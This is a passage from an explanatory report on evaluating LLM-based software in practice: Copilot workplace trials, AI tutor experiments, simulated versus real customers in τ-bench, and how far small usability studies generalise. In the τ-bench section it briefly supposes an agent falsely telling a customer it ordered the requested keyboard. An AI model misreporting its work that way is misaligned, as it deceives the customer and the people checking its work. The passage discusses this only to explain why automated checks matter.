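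The time saved may also not go into extra work. Some UK staff used it for strategy or training, and others took a lunchtime walk. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence of higher productivity, though it had collected little data on the question. The Treasury calculated that a mid-level employee would cover the cost of a licence by moving about 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value work. This is an easy target, but it accounts only for the licence, not the hours staff spend on training.

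*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) avoids self-selection by analysing an experiment in which Microsoft randomised access to Copilot among more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms. People with Copilot created slightly more Word documents and read their colleagues' documents more often. They were most likely to use it to summarise meetings, yet their time in meetings did not fall as their time on some other activities did. The researchers suggest that better records may make meetings more useful, so people move more of their work into them. A benchmark of meeting summaries could have shown that the summaries were accurate, but not that people would spend as much time in meetings as before.

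### Three trials of AI tutors

Schools and universities provide clearer evidence about outcomes because they already test people. Three randomised trials published in 2026 gave students access to an AI tutor and had very different results. They measured effects in standard deviations, which reflect how widely students' scores vary. A gain of 0.26 would move an average student ahead of about 60% of the comparison group instead of 50%.

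Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* reports that mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress, after eight weeks of teacher-led work with a tutor based on the company's own Gemini model. The strongest students gained most, so the tutor may have widened the differences within a class while raising the average.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where students had the Khan Academy learning website with an AI tutor. These students' gains were small and similar to those of students who had the website without the tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, so the trial provides little evidence about how well it teaches. It does show that making the tutor available was not enough to get these students to use it often.

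In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, a trial across 30 instructors at a US university, Liu and colleagues found that, among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. A drop of that size would move an average student to about the 36th percentile. One possible reason is that students let the tutor do work they would otherwise have learned from.

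The trials differed in the software, the students' ages, the length of use and the measure of success, so we can't conclude that the setting caused the different results. Still, a tutor that explains fractions well could plausibly produce any of the three. In Sierra Leone a teacher organised the sessions, while in Tennessee students could open the tutor with a click but mostly didn't. A school that wants to repeat the Sierra Leone result would need to copy the organised sessions as well as the software.

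### When most people do not use it

The following figures are hypothetical. Suppose a company gives an assistant to all its staff, 20% of them use it, and it improves those people's results by 0.3 standard deviations. If it has no effect on anyone else, the average gain is

0.20 × 0.3 + 0.80 × 0 = 0.06 standard deviations.

An automated benchmark can't measure uptake, because the evaluator sends every task to the software. A laboratory study usually has the same limitation. ChatBench participants, for instance, had to consult the chatbot. Such a study might correctly find a gain of 0.3 from using the software and still mislead a company that expects the same gain across its workforce, because some employees who are offered the software may not use it.

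The smaller effect is also much harder to detect. At the usual 5% significance level, and with the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect, an experiment with two equal groups needs about 15.7/d² people in each, where d is the effect in standard deviations. For an effect of 0.3, that is about 175 people per group. For 0.06, it is about 4,360, or 25 times as many.

Evaluators can estimate the assistant's effect on its users by comparing everyone who received access with everyone who didn't, then dividing the difference by the uptake: 0.06/0.20 = 0.3 standard deviations. This is safer than comparing staff who used the assistant with those who didn't. If the users would have done 0.2 standard deviations better anyway, that comparison would show a gain of 0.5 instead of 0.3. The safer method works only if access was random, people without access couldn't use the assistant, and the assistant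 had no effect on people who didn't use it.

The last condition often doesn't hold in an office. If the other 80% each lose 0.05 standard deviations because they have to correct their colleagues' drafts, the average gain falls to 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02. The 20% who use the tool would still gain 0.3 standard deviations and would probably recommend it.

Low uptake and low benefit call for different remedies. If only a few people use the assistant but they gain a lot, the company should find out why the others don't use it. If nearly everyone uses it and the average gain is still 0.06, encouraging more use will achieve almost nothing, and the company should examine the software or the work people give it.

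### Evaluating for one setting

Results like these support Angela Aristidou's 2026 proposal for context-specific evaluation, which she illustrated with examples from radiology. Evidence from radiology applies only partly to LLM-based software. Programs that detect abnormalities in scans are mostly image classifiers, so their error rates do not measure a language model's performance. A program that drafts the radiologist's report, however, may well use a language model. Both kinds of program can still raise the same questions about how they fit into a hospital's work, such as whether the output follows its reporting rules and who is responsible for a missed tumour.

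Zhao and colleagues similarly advise companies to evaluate language models within real workflows and to measure employees' well-being and skills as well as productivity. They warn that some harms build up slowly, such as a loss of professional judgement among people who rely on the software every day. They also mention "centaur evaluations", in which a person and a model solve a task together. These would reveal many communication problems at less cost than a workplace trial, but could not show whether employees would adopt the software or how it would affect their colleagues.

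### Why field evidence is hard to obtain

Results from workplace trials are slow to appear. The Treasury published its results six months after its trial ended, and the two UK departments took eight and ten months. The Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), on another AI tool, came out in September, eighteen months after that trial ended. METR's time horizon would have doubled more than four times in those eighteen months at the pace METR measured. Findings about Copilot's skill with Excel will probably be out of date after such a delay, though findings about unclear responsibility may still hold.

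The software can also change during a trial. Microsoft updated Copilot throughout the Treasury's 14-week trial, so the results don't describe any single version. Microsoft also suggested that people may need up to 12 weeks to learn to use Copilot effectively, which could leave only two weeks of skilled use to evaluate. A longer trial would give people more time to learn but would include more updates.

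Local events can be mistaken for effects of the software. The Treasury's trial began just after the national budget, so any fall in stress might have come from the end of the busiest season. Workers without the software may also have similar tools. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports that in Microsoft's experiment with 66 large firms, people without Copilot could still use ChatGPT and similar tools. Such an experiment measures what Copilot adds to the tools people already have, which will differ between a firm that allows ChatGPT and one that blocks it.

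Self-selection is the easiest of these problems to reduce. METR struggled with it because developers refused to work without AI, but an organisation that has too few licences for everyone can choose at random who gets them first. The UK department chose about 300 licence holders at random, and could have surveyed another 300 randomly chosen staff without licences for comparison. Instead, it asked licence holders to name similar colleagues, and included those colleagues only in the focus group and the observed tasks.

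Even that experiment would have been fairly small, since two groups of 300 can reliably detect only an average effect of about 0.23 standard deviations or more. If 64% of the licence holders used Copilot, it would have had to improve those users' results by about 0.36 standard deviations to be reliably detected, which is larger than the effect in any of the three tutor trials. Nearly everyone would also have had to answer the survey.

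## Can simulated users replace people in testing?

Developers can't run a workplace trial every time they change a prompt or switch models. A fixed list of questions can't test a whole conversation either, because what a user types next depends on the last reply. Many developers therefore use simulated users. They give a language model a goal and some background, tell it to play a customer or an employee, and have it exchange messages with the software under test.

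Simulated users are cheap. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tried seven models in this role and put the cost of the user's side at 0.6 to 18 cents per conversation. It is less clear whether software that does well with simulated users will do well with people. In the Oxford study of medical advice, simulated patients did better than the real participants and gave little idea of which scenarios would cause trouble. More evidence comes from customer service, where researchers have run the same benchmark with real and simulated customers.

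### How τ-bench works

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a benchmark of customer service conversations, pronounced "tau-bench". It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. Each task tests an agent, a language model that can use tools to look things up and make changes. A task has four steps:

1. The model playing the customer receives an instruction that the agent can't see. In one task, Yusuf Rossi wants to exchange a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no clicky, full-size keyboard with a backlight, he will exchange only the thermostat.
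2. The agent receives the company's policy and tools for searching and changing a database of customers, orders and products. It has to find out from the customer what he wants.
3. The two exchange messages until the conversation ends, and the agent uses its tools along the way.
4. A program compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. It also searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed, such as the size of a refund. The agent passes only if both are right.

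Nobody has to read the conversation to grade it, and the agent can word its messages in any way. The simulated customer's wording varies from run to run, so an agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed a measure of reliability, pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. If it succeeds 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

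### The same tasks with real people

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 US adults play the customers in all 165 tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task, producing 495 conversations with an agent running on GPT-5.2. The researchers then ran the same agent on the same tasks with 31 models as the customer, including four trained specifically to simulate users or behave more like people.

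Zhou and colleagues created the User-Sim Index, the average of six scores from 0 to 100, to compare the simulated customers with the real ones. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The three groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, which gives a realistic upper limit.

| Part of the index | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 87.4 | 45.1 |
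| Information pattern | How much customers reveal, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | Expressions of doubt or certainty, and questions | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations and changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Task outcomes | The agent's success rate on tasks of similar difficulty | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings | Answers to a survey about the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
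| **Index** | Average of the six | **92.7** | **76.0** |

The first four scores are based on how often certain habits appear in the customers' messages. For each habit, the score is twice the smaller of the human and simulator figures, divided by their sum, times 100. For example, GPT-4o used a polite expression such as "please" or "thanks" in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, so the score is 2 × 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or about 48. The last two scores are 100 minus the average gap between people and the simulator. The gap is in percentage points for success rates and a percentage of the scale for ratings.

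The index weights all six parts equally, and communication style accounts for over 40% of DeepSeek's shortfall. Some of that shortfall concerns habits such as using dashes, which probably make little difference to whether an agent can exchange a keyboard. DeepSeek scored less than four points below people on task outcomes. The behaviour scores also compare averages across all conversations, so a simulator could score well even if its customers were far more alike than real ones.

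More capable models did not always simulate users better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 on the index, below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7.

### Polite customers who arrive prepared

The simulated customers wrote longer and more polite messages than people did, gave more information early and rarely pushed back. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1.0% had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. In a task about returning an air purifier, the person typed just a name and postcode when the agent asked for identification, and later wasn't sure which order it was. That conversation took eight turns. On the same task, GPT-4o answered in full sentences, confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one message, and finished in three turns.

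Human and simulated customers also reacted differently to mistakes. When the agent brought up the wrong flight booking, the person replied "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o, playing the customer in the same task, apologised for not knowing the right booking and moved on to adding bags to another one. Zhou and colleagues chose these conversations as illustrations. Their counts of angry or accusing words cover every message, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake, so the counts don't directly measure how customers respond to errors.

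Cooperative customers make the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but it did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, with a success rate of up to 77.8%. It did worse with the four specialised simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty following complicated instructions, not to more realistic behaviour.

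The same problem could affect a test of the employee assistant. A simulated employee whose instructions mention Dublin will probably mention it in her first message, so the test would not show that people who leave it out get the Munich rules.

The human figure of 63.6% has weaknesses too. The participants were acting out somebody else's problem, and all of them lived in the United States. The researchers used GPT-5 to remove conversations in which people had played the role badly or answered the survey carelessly. One researcher checked 51 of its decisions and considered 40 of the conversations acceptable, but GPT-5 had rejected 6 of those 40. If GPT-5 mostly removed confused or impatient participants, the agent might do worse with real customers than this figure suggests.

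### When customers and the database disagree

A simulated user can also rate the agent after the conversation. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the participants' survey about the same conversations. On a three-point question about whether the agent felt human-like, its average answer was 1.11 points higher than people's. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. But it was slightly less likely than people to rate the task as complete, so a company can't correct the model's ratings by subtracting the same amount from each.

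The database check didn't match people's judgements either. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check. They considered 33% of the conversations that passed to be failures or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were almost the same whether the agent had passed or failed.

This doesn't show that the check was wrong in 70.6% of the cases where it failed an agent. A customer may leave satisfied because the agent said it had ordered the clicky keyboard when it had ordered a different one, and the check is then right to fail the agent. In other cases the agent may have found an acceptable solution that the benchmark's makers hadn't thought of. Later audits have also found faults in some τ-bench tasks and checks.

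The 33% is also hard to interpret. One of the survey's answers was that the task had failed because of a policy, which the agent had clearly explained. About 81% of the conversations with that answer passed the check, since refusing was the correct action. Some of the disagreements may be cases in which the agent did its job but the customer didn't get what they wanted. A company needs to measure both the accuracy of its records and the satisfaction of its customers, since neither measure can replace the other.

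### The result depends on who plays the customer

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running on GPT-4o in τ-bench's online shop, with four different models as the simulated customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Scores still depend on the simulated customer with newer models. When Jain and Sandhu kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks and changed only the simulated customer, the average score varied by 15.2 points. Two companies' scores on the same benchmark may therefore not be comparable unless both used the same simulator.

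Jain and Sandhu also checked whether the simulated customers followed their instructions, and found that they did not in 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded. Most often they gave information before the agent had asked for it, as when a phone company's customer opened with his name and number. This had little effect on the agent's success rate, but it reduced the agent's tool use by about one call on average in successful conversations, so the agent got full marks for an easier task. Real customers volunteer information too, so this measure shows whether the test ran as its makers intended, not whether the customer was realistic. Another language model judged whether customers followed their instructions, and it missed some cases in which the customer had failed to carry out a required action.

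Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and each participant did four of 18 shop tasks. To choose the 18, they ran each candidate task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and agent, and took three tasks at each of six success rates, from 0% to 100%.

The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with US participants, not far from the simulated average of 50%, but the simulation erred in both directions at different difficulty levels. On the hardest tasks, the agent always failed with the simulated customer but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Across all six difficulty levels, the simulated and human success rates differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points.

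Chance probably accounts for part of the error on the hardest tasks. An agent that can do a task one time in five will still fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Some tasks in the 0% group were therefore probably easier than they looked, and the agent would have scored higher on them in a second test even with a perfect simulator. This effect can't easily explain the overestimate at 60%, though three tasks per level is a small sample.

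### Whose English the simulator matches

The fit also varied between groups. Among their US participants, Seshadri and colleagues compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

| Group | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulated customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
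| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| Standard American English, aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| AAVE, aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference between the two US groups remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% versus 33.4%), although only 22 of them spoke AAVE. Success did not differ significantly between countries. Because every AAVE speaker in the comparison was Black and every Standard American English speaker was White, the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

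The gap for AAVE speakers may arise because the simulated customer doesn't write the way they do, or because the agent serves them worse than other people. Either way, a company looking only at a single simulated success rate would not see that some customers get worse service.

Failures also had different causes in simulated conversations than in conversations with people. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was responsible. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of failures with people. They blamed the customer for 62.2% of failures with people. Developers who read only the simulated failures would probably focus on how the agent uses its tools, but many real customers need an agent that notices a misunderstanding.

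### Telling a simulator to act more human

Asking a model to behave more realistically can make it a less accurate simulated user. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed doubt about twice as often as people did. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its error on task outcomes grew from 18 to 29 points.

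Seshadri and colleagues also had mixed results. Limiting the simulated customers' politeness brought them closer to AAVE speakers and to participants from India and Kenya, but moved them further from speakers of Standard American English and participants from Nigeria. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and a home city reduced the average gap for India by 7.9 points but increased it for Kenya by 8.6 points.

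Another approach is to write difficult behaviour into the test. In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to label 1,000 real chatbot conversations and found difficult behaviour in 22.6%, most often a request that left something out. They then wrote 1,638 tests, some with cooperative users and others with users who contradicted themselves, invented details, changed their minds or became hostile. None of the 19 models succeeded more than 40% of the time overall, and nearly all did worse with the difficult users. Such tests can show that an agent handles a change of mind badly, but not how often that would happen at a particular company. Yang and colleagues also did not compare their results with results from live users.

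### Training a simulator on real conversations

Chang and colleagues had more success by training a simulated user, based on GPT-4o, on conversations from their ChatBench experiment. They trained it on conversations about 237 of the exam questions and tested it on the other 159. Before training, it rarely made human mistakes, so it greatly overestimated how well people would do.

| How they predicted users' accuracy on each question | Correlation, users of GPT-4o | Correlation, users of Llama 3.1 8B |
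| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot alone, answering in free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Training the simulated user raised its correlation with real users' accuracy by 22 points for one chatbot and 26 for the other. This is the best evidence that a simulator can learn from people. But before training, it predicted real users' accuracy less well than testing the chatbot alone did, and for Llama the trained version was only slightly better than that baseline. The training and test conversations came from the same experiment, with the same two chatbots, so this test doesn't show whether the simulator would work on a new chatbot, which is where a developer would want to use it.

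Researchers have since trained simulators on much larger collections of conversations. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on human conversations, including some in which users had explained why they sent each message. An agent running on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with people, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when each of three leading general-purpose models played the customer. With simulators trained for the role, its success rate was within 10.3 percentage points of the rate with people.

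That human figure is the same one Zhou and colleagues obtained with the older GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused it, part of the roughly 20-point gap comes from a better agent, and the trained simulators may make that agent score lower than it would with real people. Phan and colleagues also used their simulator to train new agents, which did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, but only in tests with other simulated users.

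A simulator that sounds more human can also give worse predictions. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, compared several methods against 483 of the human conversations from the τ-bench study. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the customer, one existing method for writing realistic personas made the conversations harder to tell from human ones but increased the error in the agent's predicted success rate from 21 points to 34. Their own method, which learns from recorded conversations how to instruct the simulator, reduced the error to 12. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, using no persona came closest to the agent's success rate with human customers. A company should therefore check a simulator's results against results from people, even if its messages look convincing.

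### Which claims need people

A developer can learn a good deal from simulated users without assuming that they behave like customers.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- |
| The agent can cancel the wrong order | One simulated conversation, if a real customer could plausibly have written the messages |
| A change fixed a fault and caused no new ones | Many simulated conversations, with the same simulator and goals before and after |
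| Agent A is better than agent B | Several simulators for a first comparison, then people if the decision is important |
| Three-quarters of customers will get what they need | People |
| Customers will be satisfied | People |
| The agent serves different groups equally well | People from each group |

The comparison between two agents is the most uncertain of these. A simulator that overrates every agent by 14 points will still rank them correctly. But suppose agent A is better at asking for missing details and agent B is better at following policy. If the simulated customer supplies every detail at the start, A's strength isn't tested, and B may score higher even if A does better with real customers. The human conversations in the two τ-bench studies each involved only one agent, so they can't show whether simulated users rank agents as real people would. Kantharuban and Mueller leave this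 question to future studies with several agents.

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject and includes easy and hard cases. The number of human conversations needed depends on how small a difference the test must detect. If an agent succeeds in 78% of conversations with a simulator but only 64% with people, the simulator is far too easy, and about 160 independent conversations with each are enough to detect that reliably. A company would need almost 1,500 human conversations per agent to distinguish one that succeeds with 60% of customers from one that succeeds with 65%, and few could afford to repeat that for every new version.

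## How far can findings from a few experts be generalised?

A company that tests software with people usually has to settle for far fewer than the 1,500 conversations needed to distinguish two closely matched agents. The KICoPro study had five participants, all from one organisation. Whether five people are enough depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. They may reveal most of a product's common faults, since one person getting stuck is enough to show that a fault exists. They can give only a rough estimate of an average rating. They can also help explain why something goes wrong, and a good explanation may apply in workplaces that nobody has studied.

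### Finding problems

Suppose a problem affects a share p of users. One user has a chance of 1 − p of not running into it, and n independent users have a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of all missing it. The chance that at least one of them meets the problem is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The share of problems that a few users will find can be calculated in the same way as the chance of seeing a rare failure in a benchmark, with users in place of requests. If each of a product's problems affects 31% of users, five users will find 84% of them on average (1 − 0.69⁵), but only 41% if each problem affects 10% of users.

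| Share of users each problem affects | Found by 5 users | Found by 10 users | Users needed to find 85% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31% | 84% | 98% | About 5 |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | About 18 |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | About 37 |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | About 190 |

In *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, Nielsen and Landauer (1993) fitted this formula to 11 software evaluations. In five, researchers watched users carry out tasks, while in the other six, called heuristic evaluations, evaluators checked the interface against a list of design principles. The value of p averaged 0.31 but varied widely. It was 0.32 for a calendar and 0.12 for a bundle of office programs, where five users would find only 47% of the problems. Fifteen users tested that bundle and found 145 problems, 76 of which only one user encountered, so a sixteenth would probably have found more.

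The paper put the best number of test users at 7 for a small project, 15 for a medium-large one and 20 for a very large one, given what tests cost and what it was worth to find a fault. The recommendation of five users comes instead from Nielsen's later advice to run several small tests and fix the faults between them, but many people forgot that the tests were meant to be repeated.

Researchers still use the 1993 figures. *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026) describes a test of a product-recommendation chatbot with seven participants, chosen because Nielsen and Landauer recommended that number for a small project. The participants gave the chatbot 4.36 out of 5 on a usability questionnaire, yet the researchers found seven usability problems by asking them to think aloud. The test was worth doing, but the choice of seven participants depends on cost estimates from 1993.

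### How well the five-user rule has held up

Faulkner tested the five-user rule in *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003). Sixty people used the same software, and Faulkner drew random sets of five from them to see what share of the problems each set had found. One set found 99% and another only 55%. The worst set of ten found 80%, and the worst set of twenty found 95%. The average for sets of five was 85%, according to Fox (2015), in *The Science of Usability Testing*, a review for US government statisticians. The rule was right on average, but a company normally runs one test and can't tell whether it has recruited one of the better sets or one of the worse ones.

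Fox also describes a study of shopping websites by Spool and Schroeder in which the first five users of one site found 35% of the problems, and each of the 18 users found new ones. People can take many more routes through a large shopping site than through a timesheet. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* gives a more careful version of the rule, in which five users find about 85% of the problems that affect at least 31% of users, provided the tasks and the type of user stay the same.

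An average can mislead here because some problems affect far more users than others. Suppose half of a product's problems affect 57% of users and the other half affect 5%. The average is 31%, and if every problem affected 31% of users, five users would find about 84% of the problems. In this product, five users would find almost all the common problems but only 23% of the rare ones, or about 61% overall. Rare problems can also be serious, as when a diagram tool drops an approval step for one user in twenty.

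Even when a problem occurs during a test, an evaluator may not notice it. In one experiment that Fox reports, four evaluators watched recordings of the same test sessions and listed 93 problems between them. Of these, 20% appeared on all four lists and 46% on only one. In another, four laboratories tested the same calendar program and reported 162 problems, only 13 of which appeared in more than one laboratory's report. Adding a second observer may therefore be as useful as adding several users, particularly when users are hard to recruit. Another team might also have identified different themes in the KICoPro discussion.

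Nielsen and Landauer also showed how to estimate the number of problems a test has missed. If one session reveals 10 problems on average and two sessions together reveal 17, then p is 2 − 17/10 = 0.3, and the product has about 10/0.3, or 33, problems. Five users would find about 28 of them. The estimate varies considerably when there are few users. Across the 1993 datasets, its standard deviation was 21% of the observed total with four people and 11% with five.

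This calculation requires a record of which problems each participant had, made before the group discussed them. Lauer and colleagues collected most of their evidence from a group discussion, where one person's complaint can remind the others of something or persuade them that they had the same problem. We therefore can't work out how many problems the five participants missed.

### When the software answers differently each time

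Johnson, Becker and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Chaos to Innovation* that small tests worked well because designers used to make products behave consistently. LLM-based software can behave differently for two users, or for the same user on different days. They conclude that results from a single session can't be extrapolated even to the same person. That conclusion goes too far, and their own study supports it only indirectly. Nine families used a wellness assistant called Nova for four weeks, but researchers wrote Nova's replies behind the scenes, so the study did not measure how much a real model's replies vary.

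Varied output makes problems harder to find, but an evaluator can estimate by how much. Suppose a chatbot gives a misleading reply to one request in five, and 60% of users would believe it. If each participant makes one such request, p is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and five participants have a 47% chance of revealing the problem. If each makes five requests, each participant's chance of getting at least one misleading reply is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. That raises p to 0.40 and the chance of finding the problem to 92%. Longer sessions can therefore make up for some of the variation. The KICoPro participants had two weeks with the tool, which is a strength of that study.

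It is also harder to tell whether two people have had the same problem. In *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026) looked back at four of their own studies, two of voice assistants for cars and two of image generators. Interviews in one of the car studies showed that invented answers, delays and unexpected replies had often influenced usability ratings more than the interface design had. When an image generator produced something irrelevant from a user's scribble, the researchers couldn't always tell whether the drawing feature or the model was to blame. They recommend logging such events during each session. Showing everyone the same stored replies makes their reactions comparable but hides the variation customers will meet.

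The product may change between the first participant and the last. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) warns that commercial models can change while keeping the same version name, and that prompt formatting alone can shift accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. If a supplier updates the model halfway through a study with five participants, then in effect two have tested one product and three have tested another.

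### Estimating a score

A sample that is large enough to find common faults can still be much too small to estimate an average. For a mean score from n people with standard deviation s, the usual 95% confidence interval is

mean ± t × s/√n.

The multiplier t allows for the fact that s is itself an estimate. For large samples it is about 1.96, but for five people it is 2.78. The published means and standard deviations for KICoPro give these intervals:

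| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval | Threshold in the study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usability | 67.2 | 7.1 | About 58 to 76 | 68 |
| Trust | 48.8 | 10.5 | About 36 to 62 | 60 |
| Quality of the diagrams | 54.4 | 17.8 | About 32 to 77 | None |

The intervals for usability and trust both contain their thresholds, so the sample can't show that either score falls short among professionals in general. Someone who used 1.96 as the multiplier by mistake would get an interval of 40 to 58 for trust and wrongly conclude that the trust score among professionals was below 60.

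The result for trust is borderline, however. All five participants scored below 60, and a one-sided test for a shortfall would give a p-value of about 0.04. That would be modest evidence if the researchers had planned the test in advance and the participants had answered independently, but the participants discussed the tool's faults together before filling in the questionnaires.

The evidence for a difference between the usability and trust scores is somewhat stronger than the evidence for either shortfall. If people's scores on the two questionnaires were unrelated, the interval for the 18-point difference would run from about 3 to 34 points. The interval is probably narrower, because P5 gave the lowest scores on both, which suggests the scores are related. Similar people would probably again give lower scores on the trust questionnaire than on the usability questionnaire, though the two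 are still hard to compare.

All these intervals assume that the five people are a random sample of the relevant professionals, that they answered independently, and that scores in the wider group follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Lauer and colleagues chose participants who knew BPMN and worked for one organisation, so the first two assumptions fail. Nobody can check the third with five scores, one of which is well below the rest. The intervals are therefore probably too narrow. Lauer and colleagues were right not to claim statistical significance, but they still compared the averages with thresholds, and many readers will treat that comparison as a finding.

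If the standard deviations stayed the same, about 20 independent participants would be enough to estimate average trust to within 5 points. Showing that a usability score of 67.2 is really below 68 would take about 300, though a difference that small would hardly matter in practice.

### Why colleagues are not independent witnesses

People who work together share training, house rules and the kinds of process they deal with. If their employer's processes are unusually long, all of them will find that a tool handles long descriptions badly, and the fifth complaint adds little to the first. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent people who would provide as much information:

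n/(1 + (m − 1)r).

Here n is the total number of people, m is the number from each organisation, and r is the correlation between colleagues' answers. If r is 0, colleagues' answers are no more alike than strangers' answers. If r is 1, colleagues all give the same answer, so each organisation counts as one person. The following figures are hypothetical and assume r is 0.3.

| Sample | Effective sample size |
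| --- | --- |
| 5 people from 1 organisation | 2.3 |
| 50 people, 10 from each of 5 organisations | 13.5 |
| 500 people, 100 from each of 5 organisations | 16.3 |
| 50 people, each from a different organisation | 50 |

Interviewing ten times as many people from the same five organisations adds the equivalent of fewer than three independent participants. A company that can conduct 50 interviews should therefore spread them over many workplaces, even though holding them all in one is easier.

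Data from a single organisation also can't show how much organisations differ, so we can't calculate r from the KICoPro scores. The standard deviation of 10.5 for trust describes only how much five colleagues differed. At another employer, with shorter processes or looser labelling rules, average trust might be 45 or 75. Studying every process modeller at the first employer would give a precise average for that employer but wouldn't show what the average would be elsewhere, much as rerunning the same benchmark tasks doesn't show how a model would do on others.

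The same weakness affects studies in which a few reviewers judge many items, such as METR's study of code changes with its four maintainers. Suppose four reviewers judge 75 outputs each. If some reviewers are stricter than others, so that judgements by the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.1, the 300 judgements provide about as much information as 36 independent ones. With twelve reviewers judging 25 outputs each, that number rises to about 88. Comparisons are less affected than absolute acceptance rates when every reviewer judges both kinds of work, because a strict reviewer then lowers the acceptance rates for both.

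### Carrying an explanation to another workplace

Statistical generalisation infers a figure for a population from a sample, while analytic generalisation applies an explanation from one case to others where the same conditions hold. Researchers who study one workplace closely often want an explanation rather than a figure. *Selection, Generalization, and Theories of Cause in Case-Oriented Physics Education Research* (2013) describes analytic generalisation as connecting a case to a theory, which researchers then compare with other cases they have studied in equal detail.

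The KICoPro study's explanation for the extra waiting and checking that long descriptions cause should apply wherever the software loses details from long inputs, replies slowly, and sometimes damages earlier work when making edits. A lawyer using an assistant to draft a long contract might face all three problems, even if she has never seen a process diagram. An office whose diagram tool replies instantly and edits reliably might not, although its work is much closer to that of the five participants. Similarity between the participants and new users therefore matters less for generalising this explanation than it would for generalising an average score.

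*Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) argues that a single case can support a general claim, which some researchers have denied. It also rejects the belief that case studies are useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses that other methods must test. *Where the Model Frequently Meets the Road* (2022), on combining case studies with statistics, agrees that a process understood through one case may apply very widely. But it says a case study can only suggest where the explanation stops applying, and more cases are needed to check those limits, because an error in measuring or describing the case would mislead researchers about them.

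That caution applies strongly to KICoPro, where the chain of causes depends on what the participants remembered. The waiting may have hardly mattered, and the damaged edits may have done all the harm. A second study could test this by changing one condition, for example by giving people the same long descriptions and unreliable edits but much faster replies. If they complained just as much, the explanation would need correcting. The researchers would learn much less from repeating the study with another five people from a similar office and the same slow tool.

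### How many interviews are enough?

Researchers who interview people often stop at saturation, the point at which further interviews produce nothing new. Several teams have tried to find out when this happens. In a study by Guest, Bunce and Johnson, the first six interviews contained 94% of the most common topics and the first twelve contained 97%. Many later researchers have cited the study to justify samples of twelve.

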